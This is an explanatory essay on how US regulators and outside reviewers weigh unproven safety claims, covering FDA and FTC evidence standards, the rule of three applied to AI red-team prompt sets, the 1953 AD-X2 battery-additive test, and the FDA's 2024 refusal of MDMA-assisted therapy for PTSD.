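# How regulators and outside reviewers judge unproven safety claims about AI

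## Who must prove a safety claim, and what makes a test fair

A safety claim is a statement that a product, treatment or method keeps harm below some level, or that it reduces harm from something else. Drug companies, carmakers and sellers of security equipment make such claims, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make them too. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model. A safety claim often comes before good evidence for it, and someone then has to decide whether to accept it. That may be an agency that licenses products, an agency that polices advertising, a court, or an outside reviewer with no legal power.

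Two US agencies have detailed written rules on who must prove a safety claim and what makes a test fair. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs and riskier medical devices companies may sell. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising for nearly any product.

The two halves of the definition require different evidence. "Fewer than one in a thousand of these heaters will catch fire" is a claim about a level, and a tester can check it by counting fires. "This helmet reduces head injuries" is a claim about a difference, and to check it a tester must compare cyclists who wear the helmet with cyclists who don't. Drug law uses separate words for the two. A pill meant to prevent strokes is "effective" if it reduces strokes and "safe" if its side effects are tolerable.

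### Shown safe, shown unsafe, not shown either way

Because every drug has adverse effects, FDA judges a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on its label, according to its nonbinding draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The medical device rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the compiled rules of US federal agencies, sets a similar balance and also requires evidence showing the absence of "unreasonable risk" when users have adequate directions and warnings.

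Once someone has set a tolerable level of harm, the evidence can show that a product is safe, show that it is unsafe, or show neither. Suppose a regulator tolerates one serious failure in 1,000 uses. A good test shows that the product is safe if it puts the true failure rate below that limit with high confidence, and unsafe if it puts the rate above the limit. If the test is so small or so badly designed that rates on both sides of the limit fit the results, it shows neither.

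People often mistake a lack of proof for evidence that a product is safe or that it is dangerous. A seller cites "no evidence of harm" as if that showed the product was safe. A critic reports a regulator's refusal to approve a product as a finding of danger, when the regulator may have found only that the seller submitted too little evidence.

A product's safety can remain unproven even after a successful trial. The FDA warns that a trial large enough to demonstrate a drug's effect may still include too few people, or run for too short a time, to support a conclusion about safety. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, a 2022 handbook for advertisers, gives the example of an energy drink containing two stimulants, each of which good studies have found safe on its own. Even though no one has shown that the drink is dangerous, the seller might be unable to advertise it as safe, because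 the two stimulants may affect the body differently together and experts may want a study of the drink itself.

Raising a doubt about safety requires less evidence than settling it. Under the device rule, isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not count as valid evidence that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

### Before sale and after sale

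Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if it is missing. The burden matters most when a product is unproven, because strong evidence in either direction would settle the question regardless of who had to produce it.

Under premarket review, a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts the evidence for it. A drug company must submit proof of effectiveness and enough safety data for the FDA to weigh. A device maker must ensure that valid evidence exists and submit it. If it doesn't, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the FDA treat the missing evidence as a reason to put the device in class III, the category that needs premarket approval.

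The FTC, by contrast, does not approve health claims in advance. An advertiser must have evidence for its claim, called substantiation, when the advertisement first runs, but nobody checks it then. The agency usually learns what the evidence is by writing to a company it has begun to investigate, and the FTC (1984) said in a policy statement that it would normally not make these requests public. If the evidence falls short, the agency can seek corrective advertising, an order stopping the claim, and in some cases refunds or civil penalties.

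So the seller needs evidence under both systems, but they differ in who has to act first and what happens in the meantime. A product stays off the market while a premarket regulator delays, whereas a claim stays in circulation if an advertising regulator is slow to act.

Each arrangement has a drawback that its defenders tend to overlook. Premarket review keeps buyers from becoming unwitting test subjects, but it also holds back products that work. The FDA acknowledges this problem. For severe diseases without good treatments, it accepts more uncertainty and weighs that against the risk of "rejecting or delaying the marketing of an effective therapy". After-sale enforcement lets useful information reach buyers quickly and spares honest sellers a long wait, but before regulators act, a buyer who believes a false claim may forgo a treatment that works. FTC staff list this harm among their reasons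 for demanding strong evidence in health cases.

The legal standards themselves fit in a line each:

- **Drugs:** proof of effectiveness must come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* uncontrolled studies cannot be the sole basis for approval.
- **Medical devices:** the maker must provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness from valid scientific evidence, which can include well-documented case histories.
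- **Advertising:** an objective claim needs "competent and reliable" evidence, and a claim about health or safety needs scientific evidence of that quality, according to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*.

The phrase from drug regulation applies to effectiveness. Safety data can come from a wider range of studies, and according to the same regulation, even uncontrolled studies may provide valuable information about harm.

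### The parts of a fair test

Those phrases mean little until someone designs a test. Under the drug regulation, the purpose of a test is to separate the effect of the drug from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". Most of that also applies to testing a battery, a road or a computer program. Each part of a fair test rules out one way that a useless product could look good or a good product could look useless.

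A control group consists of the people, objects or runs that do not get the intervention, and it shows what would have happened anyway. Colicky babies cry less and less over their first twelve weeks whatever they drink, so a parent who changes formula in week four will probably see an improvement. The FTC staff describe a similar problem in a trial of a protein shake for osteoarthritis, which had 200 subjects and a proper control group. Those who drank the shake improved significantly between the first day and the ninetieth, but the control group improved too. The difference between the groups was not significant, so the trial did not prove that the shake had any effect.

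Besides a placebo, the drug regulation recognises comparison with another dose, no treatment, an existing treatment, or past patients. If patients on the new treatment and an existing one do equally well, researchers cannot tell from the trial alone whether both treatments worked or neither did. Past patients are a weak comparison because researchers can rarely establish how similar they were to those in the trial. Regulators mostly reserve this design for diseases with high and predictable mortality, or for effects that anyone can see, such as that of a general anaesthetic.

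Random assignment keeps the two groups in a test from differing systematically before it begins. If cautious drivers are the ones who buy a collision alarm, their cars will crash less often with or without it. Researchers can try to match the groups on factors such as age and mileage, but only on those they have thought to measure. Assigning the alarms by coin toss also balances the other factors, on average and in large enough groups.

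Blinding keeps participants or assessors from knowing who received the intervention, so that their hopes do not affect the results. It can fail even when the protocol requires it. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, testing a drug with effects so noticeable that patients commonly guess which group they are in. Patients who believe they have the real drug may try harder. In the agency's view, such a trial may not be adequate and well-controlled, even though it is randomised and uses a placebo. Counting deaths instead would leave much less room for this bias.

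An endpoint is the outcome that a test measures, and testers should fix it before they see any data. Otherwise they can measure many things and report whichever came out well. The FTC staff imagine a brain-stimulation device for depression that is tested on eight measures and shows a significant benefit on one. If the device does nothing, and if the eight measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one "success" is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. The maker of the osteoarthritis shake does the same with subgroups. After the main comparison fails, it searches the data and finds a benefit among patients with the mildest disease. That finding is a decent reason to run another trial on such patients, but poor evidence that the shake helps them.

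The choice of endpoint matters as well as its timing. A surrogate endpoint is an easier measure used in place of the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, but they rely on the assumption that an effect on the surrogate predicts an effect on how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA wants scientific evidence for that assumption.

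The FDA's default for new drugs used to be two trials. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the June 2026 draft as moving the default to one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. At the customary threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. After one trial each, 80 working drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones would pass, so more than a fifth of the successes would be false. Requiring a second independent trial would reduce the number of useless drugs that pass to fewer than one on average, but it would also reject about 16 of the working drugs, leaving 64.

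In its draft, the FDA addresses this partly by saying it may want a stricter threshold for a single trial when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. The agency also notes that two trials with the same design share any flaw in it, so two trials with different designs can be more persuasive if they reach the same conclusion.

Testing under realistic conditions guards against results that are true but don't apply to the intended use. A tea that improves thinking in patients with poor circulation to the brain may do nothing for healthy adults. Software that improves scores on three laboratory tasks of working memory may not help anyone find lost keys. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the same point about an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Its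 accuracy, measured against ophthalmologists' judgement, is good evidence that it can detect the disease in such photographs. But this doesn't establish that a particular clinic should let it guide referrals, since image quality, patients and the surrounding care may all differ there. They would let institutions rely on a system only within the scope its evidence supports.

A written protocol, agreed beforehand, fixes the question, the endpoint, the method of analysis and who may take part. Public registration makes it harder for a company to hide a failed trial. FTC staff give the example of a juice maker that ran a good 100-person study, found no benefit, changed the endpoint, ran a weaker 50-person study and advertised the second result. If a claimant and a regulator agree on the protocol together, they will have less to dispute about the result, though some disagreement will remain. The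 FDA urges companies to discuss their plans early but reserves its final judgement until it has reviewed the application.

The last part is an independent tester. The drug regulation requires measures against bias among subjects, observers and analysts, but it does not bar a company from testing its own drug. People outside the company are involved mainly at the review stage, when they examine the study. FTC staff do give extra weight to replication by independent researchers, because a single study may contain undetected systematic biases "despite the best intentions of sponsors and investigators". That reason is sensible because it applies to honest companies too.

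### What a run without failures proves

A claim about a level of harm poses its own problem because even the best possible test result, many runs with no failures, can't show whether the true failure rate is zero or just too low to have been noticed. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on that rate.

Let p be the true probability of a failure in any one trial, and let n be the number of independent trials. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any p so large that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the p that solves

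(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials show no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur credits the formal version of this bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts. For n = 520, the exact equation gives 0.574% and the shortcut gives 0.577%, so 520 trials without a failure cannot rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.57%. This is an upper limit, and the real rate may be far lower. But a product that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 520 trials about 59% of the time, and a failure rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 failures over a million uses.

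Whether 520 clean trials show that a product is safe depends on the tolerable level of harm. If the limit is 1%, they do, and 299 would have been enough. If the limit is 0.1%, the product remains unproven, and it would take about 3,000 clean trials to change that. For a limit of one in a million the number is about three million. (How much weight a clean result deserves when people are deliberately trying to make an AI system fail is a harder question, which the bound does not settle.)

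The formula works only if the trials are independent. If the 520 prompts are really 52 prompts in ten wordings each, and the ten always pass or fail together, then n is 52 and the upper limit rises to about 5.6%. The trials must also resemble real use, since 520 drives on dry roads put no limit on the failure rate in snow. The tester must also notice every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the limit on the true rate doubles to about 1.15%.

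The rule also cannot show whether the product does better than its rivals, or than no product at all. For that, the tester again needs a control group.

### After a refusal

A refused claimant has several options and usually starts with the cheapest. It can submit new data, which is the only option that can change a product's unproven status. For US drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) also has separate sections for the "complete response letter", in which the FDA explains why it will not approve an application as it stands, for dispute resolution inside the agency, and for formal refusal. A company can also challenge the test by petitioning the FDA to waive one of the criteria for an adequate and well-controlled study, even after the study is over. It must explain why the criterion does not reasonably apply and what it did instead.

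An applicant can also ask for a formal hearing, but the evidence requirement still applies. Under the 1985 text in FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4*, a request for a hearing about effectiveness generally had to rest on adequate and well-controlled studies, including protocols and raw data. A company whose trials had already failed to meet that standard would face the same problem at the hearing.

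Regulators use advisory panels to get advice from outside experts. For medical devices, classification panels review the evidence and recommend how strictly the FDA should regulate a device, and the head of the FDA then decides. A favourable recommendation can embarrass an agency that wants to refuse, but the panel cannot overrule the agency.

In court, the argument often shifts from the evidence to the agency's powers and procedures, as it did in two advertising cases from 2026. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court vacated an FTC order against false advertising in a ruling about the agency's use of in-house proceedings. A federal judge in Utah dismissed a suit by Xlear, a maker of nasal sprays, against the FTC's demand for substantiation of health claims. *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel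 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge found the challenge premature, which left the FTC's guidance in place and the company's main legal argument undecided.

A claimant can turn to politics at any stage. Congress set the evidence standard for drugs by statute and can change it, and agencies adjust how they apply it under outside pressure. The FDA says that conversations with patients and carers, many of whom would accept less certainty for earlier access, have reinforced its flexible approach to severe diseases. Political campaigning adds no data about the product, but it can change the verdict by changing how much proof the regulator demands.

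## The AD-X2 battery additive: a test designed to satisfy both sides

In 1953 the head of a US government laboratory briefly lost his job because of political pressure on behalf of the seller of AD-X2, a car-battery additive. The dispute was over whether the additive worked, not whether it was safe. It is still useful for judging safety claims because the two sides tried to agree on the terms of a fair test in advance and left an unusually full record of the attempt.

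### A powder with satisfied customers

A lead-acid battery produces current by turning the material on its plates into lead sulphate, and charging reverses the process. If the battery stands discharged for months, the sulphate hardens into large crystals and the battery becomes difficult to charge. Mechanics call such a battery "sulphated". Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator who ran a company called Pioneers in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 as a remedy. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) lists advertising claims for the powder, including that it would return about 70% of discarded sulphated batteries to service.

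The Bureau, a federal laboratory now called NIST, began testing battery additives in 1919 and never found one that helped, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. The Bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was mainly magnesium sulphate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulphate (Glauber's salt), a mixture they had already tested and dismissed. Ritchie insisted that his version was different. He had hired Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist and co-author of a standard thermodynamics textbook, who agreed with him.

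Many customers agreed too, including some battery technicians in the armed forces. Of the six main military trials, two had results favourable to AD-X2 and four did not. The favourable trials had no control group, and critics including George Vinal, who ran the Bureau's battery work, pointed out that the same batteries might have recovered just as well with a slow charge and no powder.

The FTC entered the dispute after a business group that monitored advertising and a battery makers' association complained. Its investigators in San Francisco found so many satisfied users that they recommended a laboratory test, and in March 1950 the commission asked the Bureau to check six advertising claims. The Bureau replied in May that it had found no reduction in harmful sulphation. The FTC asked again in February 1952, because the first tests had used samples from the Oakland Better Business Bureau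 rather than the commission's own. By then the Post Office, which could cut off a company's mail for fraud, had requested separate tests.

By this time the Bureau's neutrality was open to doubt. In 1950 it had broken its own rule against naming brands by giving the National Better Business Bureau an unfavourable opinion of AD-X2 to publish, in a bulletin of which 50,000 copies went out. Ritchie's distributors then wrote to their senators, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of 1951. A laboratory that has already announced its verdict needs stronger safeguards against bias than most, so Ritchie had good reason to ask for a new test on terms he could accept.

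### Agreeing on the terms

Ritchie already had a protocol, dated June 1951, which he called the "Suicide Test". The tester would treat ten old sulphated batteries, leave ten others untreated, and charge all of them for days. He would then open half of each group for inspection and discharge the rest. Ritchie predicted that the treated plates would be soft, porous and sound, while the untreated positive plates would fall apart under pressure and twisting.

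Allen Astin, acting director of the National Bureau of Standards, accepted most of Ritchie's protocol in a letter of 23 May 1952, which the Bureau printed in the appendices to its report. His main changes improved the test. Under Ritchie's protocol, the tester would treat, say, the odd-numbered batteries and charge the two groups on separate circuits, so a fault in one circuit could look like an effect of the powder. Astin wanted to choose the treated cells at random, put both treated and untreated cells on each circuit, and keep the code identifying them to himself until the end.

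Ritchie and Astin disagreed about whether to limit the battery acid's specific gravity, its density compared with water, which rises as a battery charges. Ritchie's protocol required the tester to draw off acid and add water whenever the reading passed 1.280. Astin proposed leaving the acid alone. Ritchie replied on 26 May that they had agreed on the 1.280 limit at a meeting, and that stronger acid would damage the negative plates and the separators between plates. The Bureau used a higher limit, which applied only if several cells passed it. That never happened, so the staff did not dilute the acid, although by the third day the average reading on two of the three charging lines was about 1.295.

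Ritchie did not agree in advance to accept an unfavorable result, and this less technical gap in the agreement mattered more. Astin had asked him to accept that, if the test did not establish the product's usefulness, "it has not been possible to demonstrate the value of your product". Ritchie replied that if he won, the Bureau should withdraw its publication on additives and publicly repair the damage to his reputation, but he did not say what he would concede if he lost. The Bureau went ahead anyway.

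### The June 1952 test

The Bureau obtained 25 heavy-duty batteries, of a type common in buses, that had been stored in a Navy depot for about four years. Ritchie chose the commercial battery shop that opened them. Nine had damaged plates or terminals and were excluded. Ritchie approved the other 16, and the shop rewired each as two six-volt batteries sharing a tray, for a total of 32 batteries.

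In ten of the trays, either both batteries got the powder or neither did. Ritchie had asked for this arrangement to prevent heat from passing between treated and untreated batteries. In the other six, one battery got the powder and its neighbour served as the control. Astin used a table of random numbers to decide which batteries to treat and added the powder himself, with one helper from outside the battery laboratory and nobody else in the room. The National Bureau of Standards reports that no one who measured, inspected or watched the batteries knew which had been treated. The staff took no readings before charging began, because the powder makes the acid denser and comparing readings from before and after could have revealed the treated cells. A representative of Ritchie's company was present throughout.

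After four days of charging, the staff set aside ten batteries for inspection and discharged the other 22, first at 300 amperes, roughly what a starter motor draws, and then at lower rates. These were the averages per battery:

| Measurement | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in specific gravity, whole trays | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| Rise in specific gravity, pairs sharing a tray | 0.175 | 0.194 |
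| Total output, whole trays (watt-hours) | 205.7 | 200.6 |
| Total output, pairs sharing a tray (watt-hours) | 211.5 | 212.3 |
| Output at 300 amperes, whole trays (watt-hours) | 127.3 | 133.2 |
| Output at 300 amperes, pairs sharing a tray (watt-hours) | 124.5 | 131.7 |

Old batteries vary a great deal, so the Bureau's statisticians calculated how likely each difference was to arise by chance. In the ten whole trays, for example, specific gravity rose more in the untreated group. Ten trays can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the powder did nothing, each tray would have shown the same rise in either group, so the statisticians counted the divisions that would favour the "untreated" group at least as strongly as the real one did. There were 7, a probability of 2.8%, or 5.6% if differences in either direction count. The pairs differed in the same direction, and the chance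 of both results together was below 0.3%, so the untreated batteries apparently charged slightly better.

Only one figure in the table favours AD-X2, the total output of the whole trays, where treated batteries delivered about five watt-hours more. That comparison uses three treated and three untreated trays. There are 20 ways to label three of the six trays "treated", and 6 of them give the "treated" group at least as large an advantage, so the result is very weak evidence that the additive works.

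Comparing the batteries in pairs gives better evidence, because batteries in the same tray tended to be strong or weak together. The five paired differences in total output give a 95% interval for the powder's effect, from a loss of about 4.9 watt-hours to a gain of about 3.3, on an output of about 212. The data are therefore consistent with a gain of 1.5%, but not with the revival of a dead battery. At 300 amperes, the treated batteries did about 5% worse, a difference that was just statistically significant at the usual threshold.

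The inspection tested Ritchie's prediction most directly. Nine judges, including Ritchie and his assistant, each compared every pair of the ten opened batteries, 45 comparisons in all, without knowing which were treated. The Bureau then ranked the batteries from 1 to 10 by their combined scores. The treated batteries' ranks added up to 27 and the untreated batteries' ranks to 28, the most even split possible. None of the untreated plates had even warped. Ritchie and his assistant did no better than the other judges at telling treated batteries from untreated ones.

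The Bureau stored the 22 discharged batteries for eight months and then charged and discharged them seven more times. The total output of the treated and untreated groups differed by less than 0.2%.

### Which objections had force

By the Bureau's account, Ritchie never asked to stop the test and seemed content with the inspection. But he did not treat the result as final. After the Bureau circulated it, a staff member of the Senate's small business committee asked for further tests that Ritchie and two academics had suggested. The Bureau agreed to run them if Ritchie supplied batteries that would not take a charge, but he never did. The year before, in a letter to a senator that NIST quotes, the Bureau had complained that sellers' "recommended methods of test change as each previous one is refuted".

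That complaint is fair, but it does not answer every objection. Ritchie was right that the Bureau had departed from his limit on specific gravity. He had restated the limit in writing, and the Bureau says that the two sides agreed to some of the later changes only in conversation, which is a poor way to amend a protocol. But the departure can hardly explain the result. The Bureau handled treated and untreated batteries alike, so stronger acid could hide a benefit only if the powder stopped working above a specific gravity of 1.280. In another test, the Bureau used 18 discarded car batteries, most with a specific gravity below 1.280, and followed a procedure written by Ritchie's consultant, Randall. The 27 treated cells delivered about 7% less than the 27 untreated ones.

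The charge also lasted only about 97 hours, although the protocol required at least 120. The shortfall matters because Ritchie expected prolonged charging to ruin the untreated plates. The test based on Randall's procedure again helps address the problem because it included a seven-day overcharge, after which the treated cells delivered an average of 32.4 ampere-hours and the untreated cells 38.3.

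Ritchie's objection to judges from other government agencies was weak. Those judges did not know the code, and excluding them would not have helped his case, because his own rankings showed no preference for the treated batteries.

Ritchie's demand for a field test deserves more respect. He and Randall had long argued that only batteries in daily use could show what AD-X2 did, although they had developed it in the laboratory. The Army had run a field test on 200 batteries, with untreated ones for comparison, and found no benefit. Ritchie replied that the Army had not followed his specifications. Astin considered laboratory tests more informative, because differences in driving, weather and maintenance can hide a small effect in the field. He was right about precision, but a test of old batteries over a week or so cannot directly check a promise that new ones will last years longer. The Bureau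 had found no physical or chemical change that could lengthen a battery's life, and inferred that new batteries would not last longer. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence against the claim of longer life than the blinded test is against the claim that AD-X2 restores sulphated batteries.

### The MIT tests and the Senate committee

In December 1952 the Senate committee published a statement that effectively endorsed AD-X2. The statement relied on tests by Harold Weber at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and on an analysis by the committee's own consultant, the chemist Keith Laidler. The committee described the MIT results as "in sharp contrast" to the Bureau's. The Bureau had declined to take part in the MIT work because it thought the product's supporters would more readily accept unfavorable results from tests the Bureau had not helped run.

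The two laboratories had largely asked different questions. The National Bureau of Standards, which was a party to the dispute, reports that it could reproduce some of Weber's observations, but that others contradicted its own controlled experiments. It found a slight gain in output when the acid was very weak (specific gravity below 1.100) and the discharge was slow. The gain vanished with acid of normal strength or at high currents, and a plain mixture of the two salts produced it just as well. A car battery needs stronger acid and must deliver 300 amperes or more to start an engine. Weber's report stated that the tests had not established a link to any benefit in normal use, but the committee treated the effect as support for a product that people bought to start their cars.

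To check the MIT findings, the Bureau ran another experiment in January 1953. It drained 30 discarded three-cell batteries and refilled them with weak acid or distilled water. In each battery, one cell got AD-X2, one got the ordinary salts as a second control, and one got nothing. This design let the Bureau test both whether the powder worked and whether Ritchie's version had something the ordinary salts lacked. The three groups showed no significant difference in output.

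### Astin's removal and return

In February 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order that barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new secretary of commerce and Astin's superior, persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the order. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it (Martin, *Physics Today*, 2025). In late March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign. Weeks said the Bureau had not been objective enough and had ignored "the play of the market place".

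Scientific societies organised a protest within days, and scores of the Bureau's technical staff threatened to leave. On 17 April Weeks let Astin stay on while the National Academy of Sciences, a body of leading researchers that advises the government, examined the Bureau's work. The protest first saved Astin's position, and the scientific review came later. This suggests that good methods alone may not protect a testing body. The code, the random numbers and the nine judges had protected the result from the Bureau's prejudices, but they did not protect its director from a minister who preferred the customers' opinion.

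The customers were also the main subject when Astin testified before the Senate committee in June. Its chairman, Edward Thye, repeatedly argued that people who kept buying the powder "can't be all fools". Astin answered that explaining their loyalty would take market research, which was not the Bureau's job. He was being scrupulous, but he could have given a good answer, because his staff had worked out in some detail how honest and experienced people could be misled.

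The instructions for AD-X2 were to clean the battery posts, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly. Slow charging, repeated with discharges in between, is a standard way to revive a sulphated battery, and it works with or without an additive. A garage that normally gave batteries a quick charge would see a real improvement the first time it followed Ritchie's directions, and would have no reason to repeat the procedure without the powder.

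Mechanics' instruments could also mislead them. Charging produces heavy acid that sinks, but a mechanic draws his sample from the top. In one Bureau experiment, a cell's reading after three hours indicated a 17.5% charge when the true charge was about 35%. The reading catches up later, as gas bubbles stir the liquid. Someone who added the powder in the meantime would see a battery that "would not take a charge" suddenly seem to take one, and the dissolved salts would raise the reading slightly more.

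Many of the "dead" batteries were not dead either. In early 1952 the Bureau inspected 184 batteries that drivers had traded in for new ones and found 74 of them, or 40%, fit for use as they were. A dealer who treated all 184 with AD-X2 could have reported 74 successes even if the powder had no effect.

None of this persuaded the committee, which concluded that it was still an open question whether AD-X2 worked. The Academy's reports, released in October 1953, supported the Bureau's general conduct and its tests of the additive. Weeks then agreed to keep Astin, who ran the Bureau until 1969.

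Ritchie kept his business too, and announced that he would "pour this material in every battery in the United States". At about the same time, as Martin recounts, the Post Office cancelled the fraud order because it could not prove that he had meant to deceive, and it cited the committee's view that the science was unsettled. To establish fraud, the government had to show what Ritchie believed, so a sincere seller of a useless product could win. His sincerity would not have helped him under a substantiation rule like the one the FTC now applies to advertisers.

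## MDMA-assisted therapy: a refusal after two positive trials

The verdict on Ritchie's batteries deserves trust in large part because the judges who inspected them could not tell which had been treated. Blinding is much harder with MDMA, the illegal drug often sold as ecstasy, because most people who take it notice its effects. In August 2024 the FDA refused to approve MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even though it had beaten a placebo in both trials meant to support approval.

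Lykos Therapeutics, a company that the nonprofit Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) had created to bring MDMA to market, applied to sell the drug in capsules for adults with PTSD. Patients would take it in three supervised sessions during a four-month course that included psychotherapy. In a briefing document for its outside advisers, the FDA (2024) noted that it had approved only two drugs for PTSD, both antidepressants, and that response rates rarely exceed 60%.

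### Two trials with one design

Phase 3 trials are the late, relatively large studies that a company runs to support an application. Lykos submitted two, MAPP1 and MAPP2. Participants had three preparatory therapy sessions and then three medication sessions of about eight hours each, at least three weeks apart. After each medication session, they had three therapy sessions to talk through the experience. Half the participants, chosen at random, took MDMA in the medication sessions, and the other half took an inactive placebo. Both groups got the same kind of therapy.

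The main endpoint was the change after 18 weeks in a score from 0 to 80, which an interviewer assigns after asking about 20 symptoms. Interviewers from a central pool worked by video and did not know who had taken MDMA.

| | MAPP1 | MAPP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of PTSD | Severe | Moderate or severe |
| Participants randomised | 91 | 104 |
| Average fall in score, MDMA | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| Average fall in score, placebo | 12.6 | 14.8 |
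| Difference (95% interval) | 11.9 (6.3 to 17.4) | 8.9 (4.1 to 13.7) |

*MDMA-assisted therapy for severe PTSD*, which reported the first trial, gives the difference as 0.91 standard deviations, which is large for a psychiatric treatment. Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues (2023) reported the second trial in *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD*. The FDA had agreed to count a fall of 10 points as a response to treatment. That threshold applies to one person's change over time, not to the difference between groups, so the 8.9 in the table does not fall short of it.

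### Why random assignment did not settle it

Functional unblinding happens when a drug's effects show participants which group they are in. At the FDA's request, Lykos asked people at the end of MAPP2 what they thought they had taken. Of the 52 who answered in the MDMA group, 49 (94%) guessed correctly, and 41 of those were certain. In the placebo group, 33 of 44 (75%) guessed correctly. With perfect blinding, about half would have been right.

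Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, before participants take the capsules, but it doesn't prevent differences from arising afterwards. If people who feel the drug working expect to recover, and that expectation helps them or makes them describe their symptoms more hopefully, the effect will occur almost entirely in the MDMA group. Keeping the interviewers unaware of who received MDMA only partly solves this problem, because they score what participants tell them. The therapists could probably also tell who had received the drug from how people behaved in the sessions.

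Suppose, as a rough model, that believing you took MDMA improves your score by *b* points, whatever you really took. In the MDMA group 94% believed it, and in the placebo group 20% did (9 of 44), so expectation would add about 0.74*b* to the difference between the groups. To explain the whole 8.9 points, *b* would have to be about 12. That seems like a lot, given that the placebo group improved by 14.8 points in total, including the effect of months of therapy. But a *b* of 5.6 would lower the bottom of the 95% interval to zero, and the trial could then no longer rule out that the drug does nothing.

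Nobody knows the value of *b*, and the trial can't be used to estimate it. Only three people in the MDMA group did not think they had taken the drug, which is too few for a comparison. The survey also came at the end, when some participants may have inferred from their improvement that they had taken MDMA. The high rate of correct guesses could therefore be partly a result of the drug working.

The FDA had raised the problem in 2016, before either trial began. It suggested giving the control group niacin, which produces noticeable physical effects, or a low dose of MDMA. The applicant replied that both might make patients worse, and in one earlier study, five people given 25 mg of MDMA did have higher symptom scores afterwards. That evidence is thin, but the worry is reasonable, because a control treatment that harms people makes the drug look better than it is. In 2017 the agency accepted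 the inactive placebo, writing "we agree with your proposed plan" while noting that it still had concerns about the blinding. A few months later it formally agreed to the design, though such an agreement does not promise that the results will be good enough for approval.

### The other objections

The most avoidable fault was in the safety records. In 2017 the FDA told the applicant to document every event associated with potential abuse of the drug. The protocol for MAPP2 defined an adverse event broadly enough to include a pleasant one. But the training slides and safety manual instructed trial staff to leave out "positive or favorable effects", so effects such as euphoria went unrecorded. These effects help show whether patients will misuse the drug and how long they remain impaired, which a clinic has to know before it sends them home. Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection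 Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos* reports the company's explanation that it had taken "adverse" to mean untoward or unfavourable. Rick Doblin, the founder of MAPS, said he had "no idea" why nobody collected the data. FDA inspectors also found several unreported adverse events at two or more sites. People who said they knew of these events called them trivial.

It was also hard to tell whether the benefit lasted, which matters because three doses are supposed to help with a chronic illness. Lykos followed up 142 participants from the two trials at a single visit, between six months and more than two years later. Those who had taken MDMA had kept their improvement and added to it. Among participants from MAPP2, scores were down 28 points from the start in the MDMA group and 16 in the placebo group. However, about a quarter of the original participants did not take part, and in both groups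 they had been doing worse, by about 10 points, when the trials ended. Their absence probably inflates the improvement within each group more than the difference between the groups. The treatments that people sought in the meantime are harder to discount. Most had more psychotherapy, 12 had therapy with ketamine and 20 reported taking illicit MDMA.

About 40% of participants had used MDMA before the trials. In a national survey, between 16% and 21% of people with moderate or severe mental illness had used it. Previous users are more likely to recognise the drug and to expect it to help, which makes the unblinding worse, and they may respond differently from other patients.

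The trials also could not show what the psychotherapy contributed, because every participant received it. They tested whether MDMA adds something to therapy, but researchers would have to give some people MDMA without therapy to find out whether the drug needs it. This gap is awkward for the FDA, which does not regulate psychotherapy and has limited room to describe it on a drug label.

MDMA also raises blood pressure and heart rate. None of the 426 people who took it in the company's trials had a heart attack, a brain haemorrhage or a torn aorta. By the rule of three, the rate of each could be as high as about 0.7%, and this limit applies only to patients whom doctors had screened for heart conditions.

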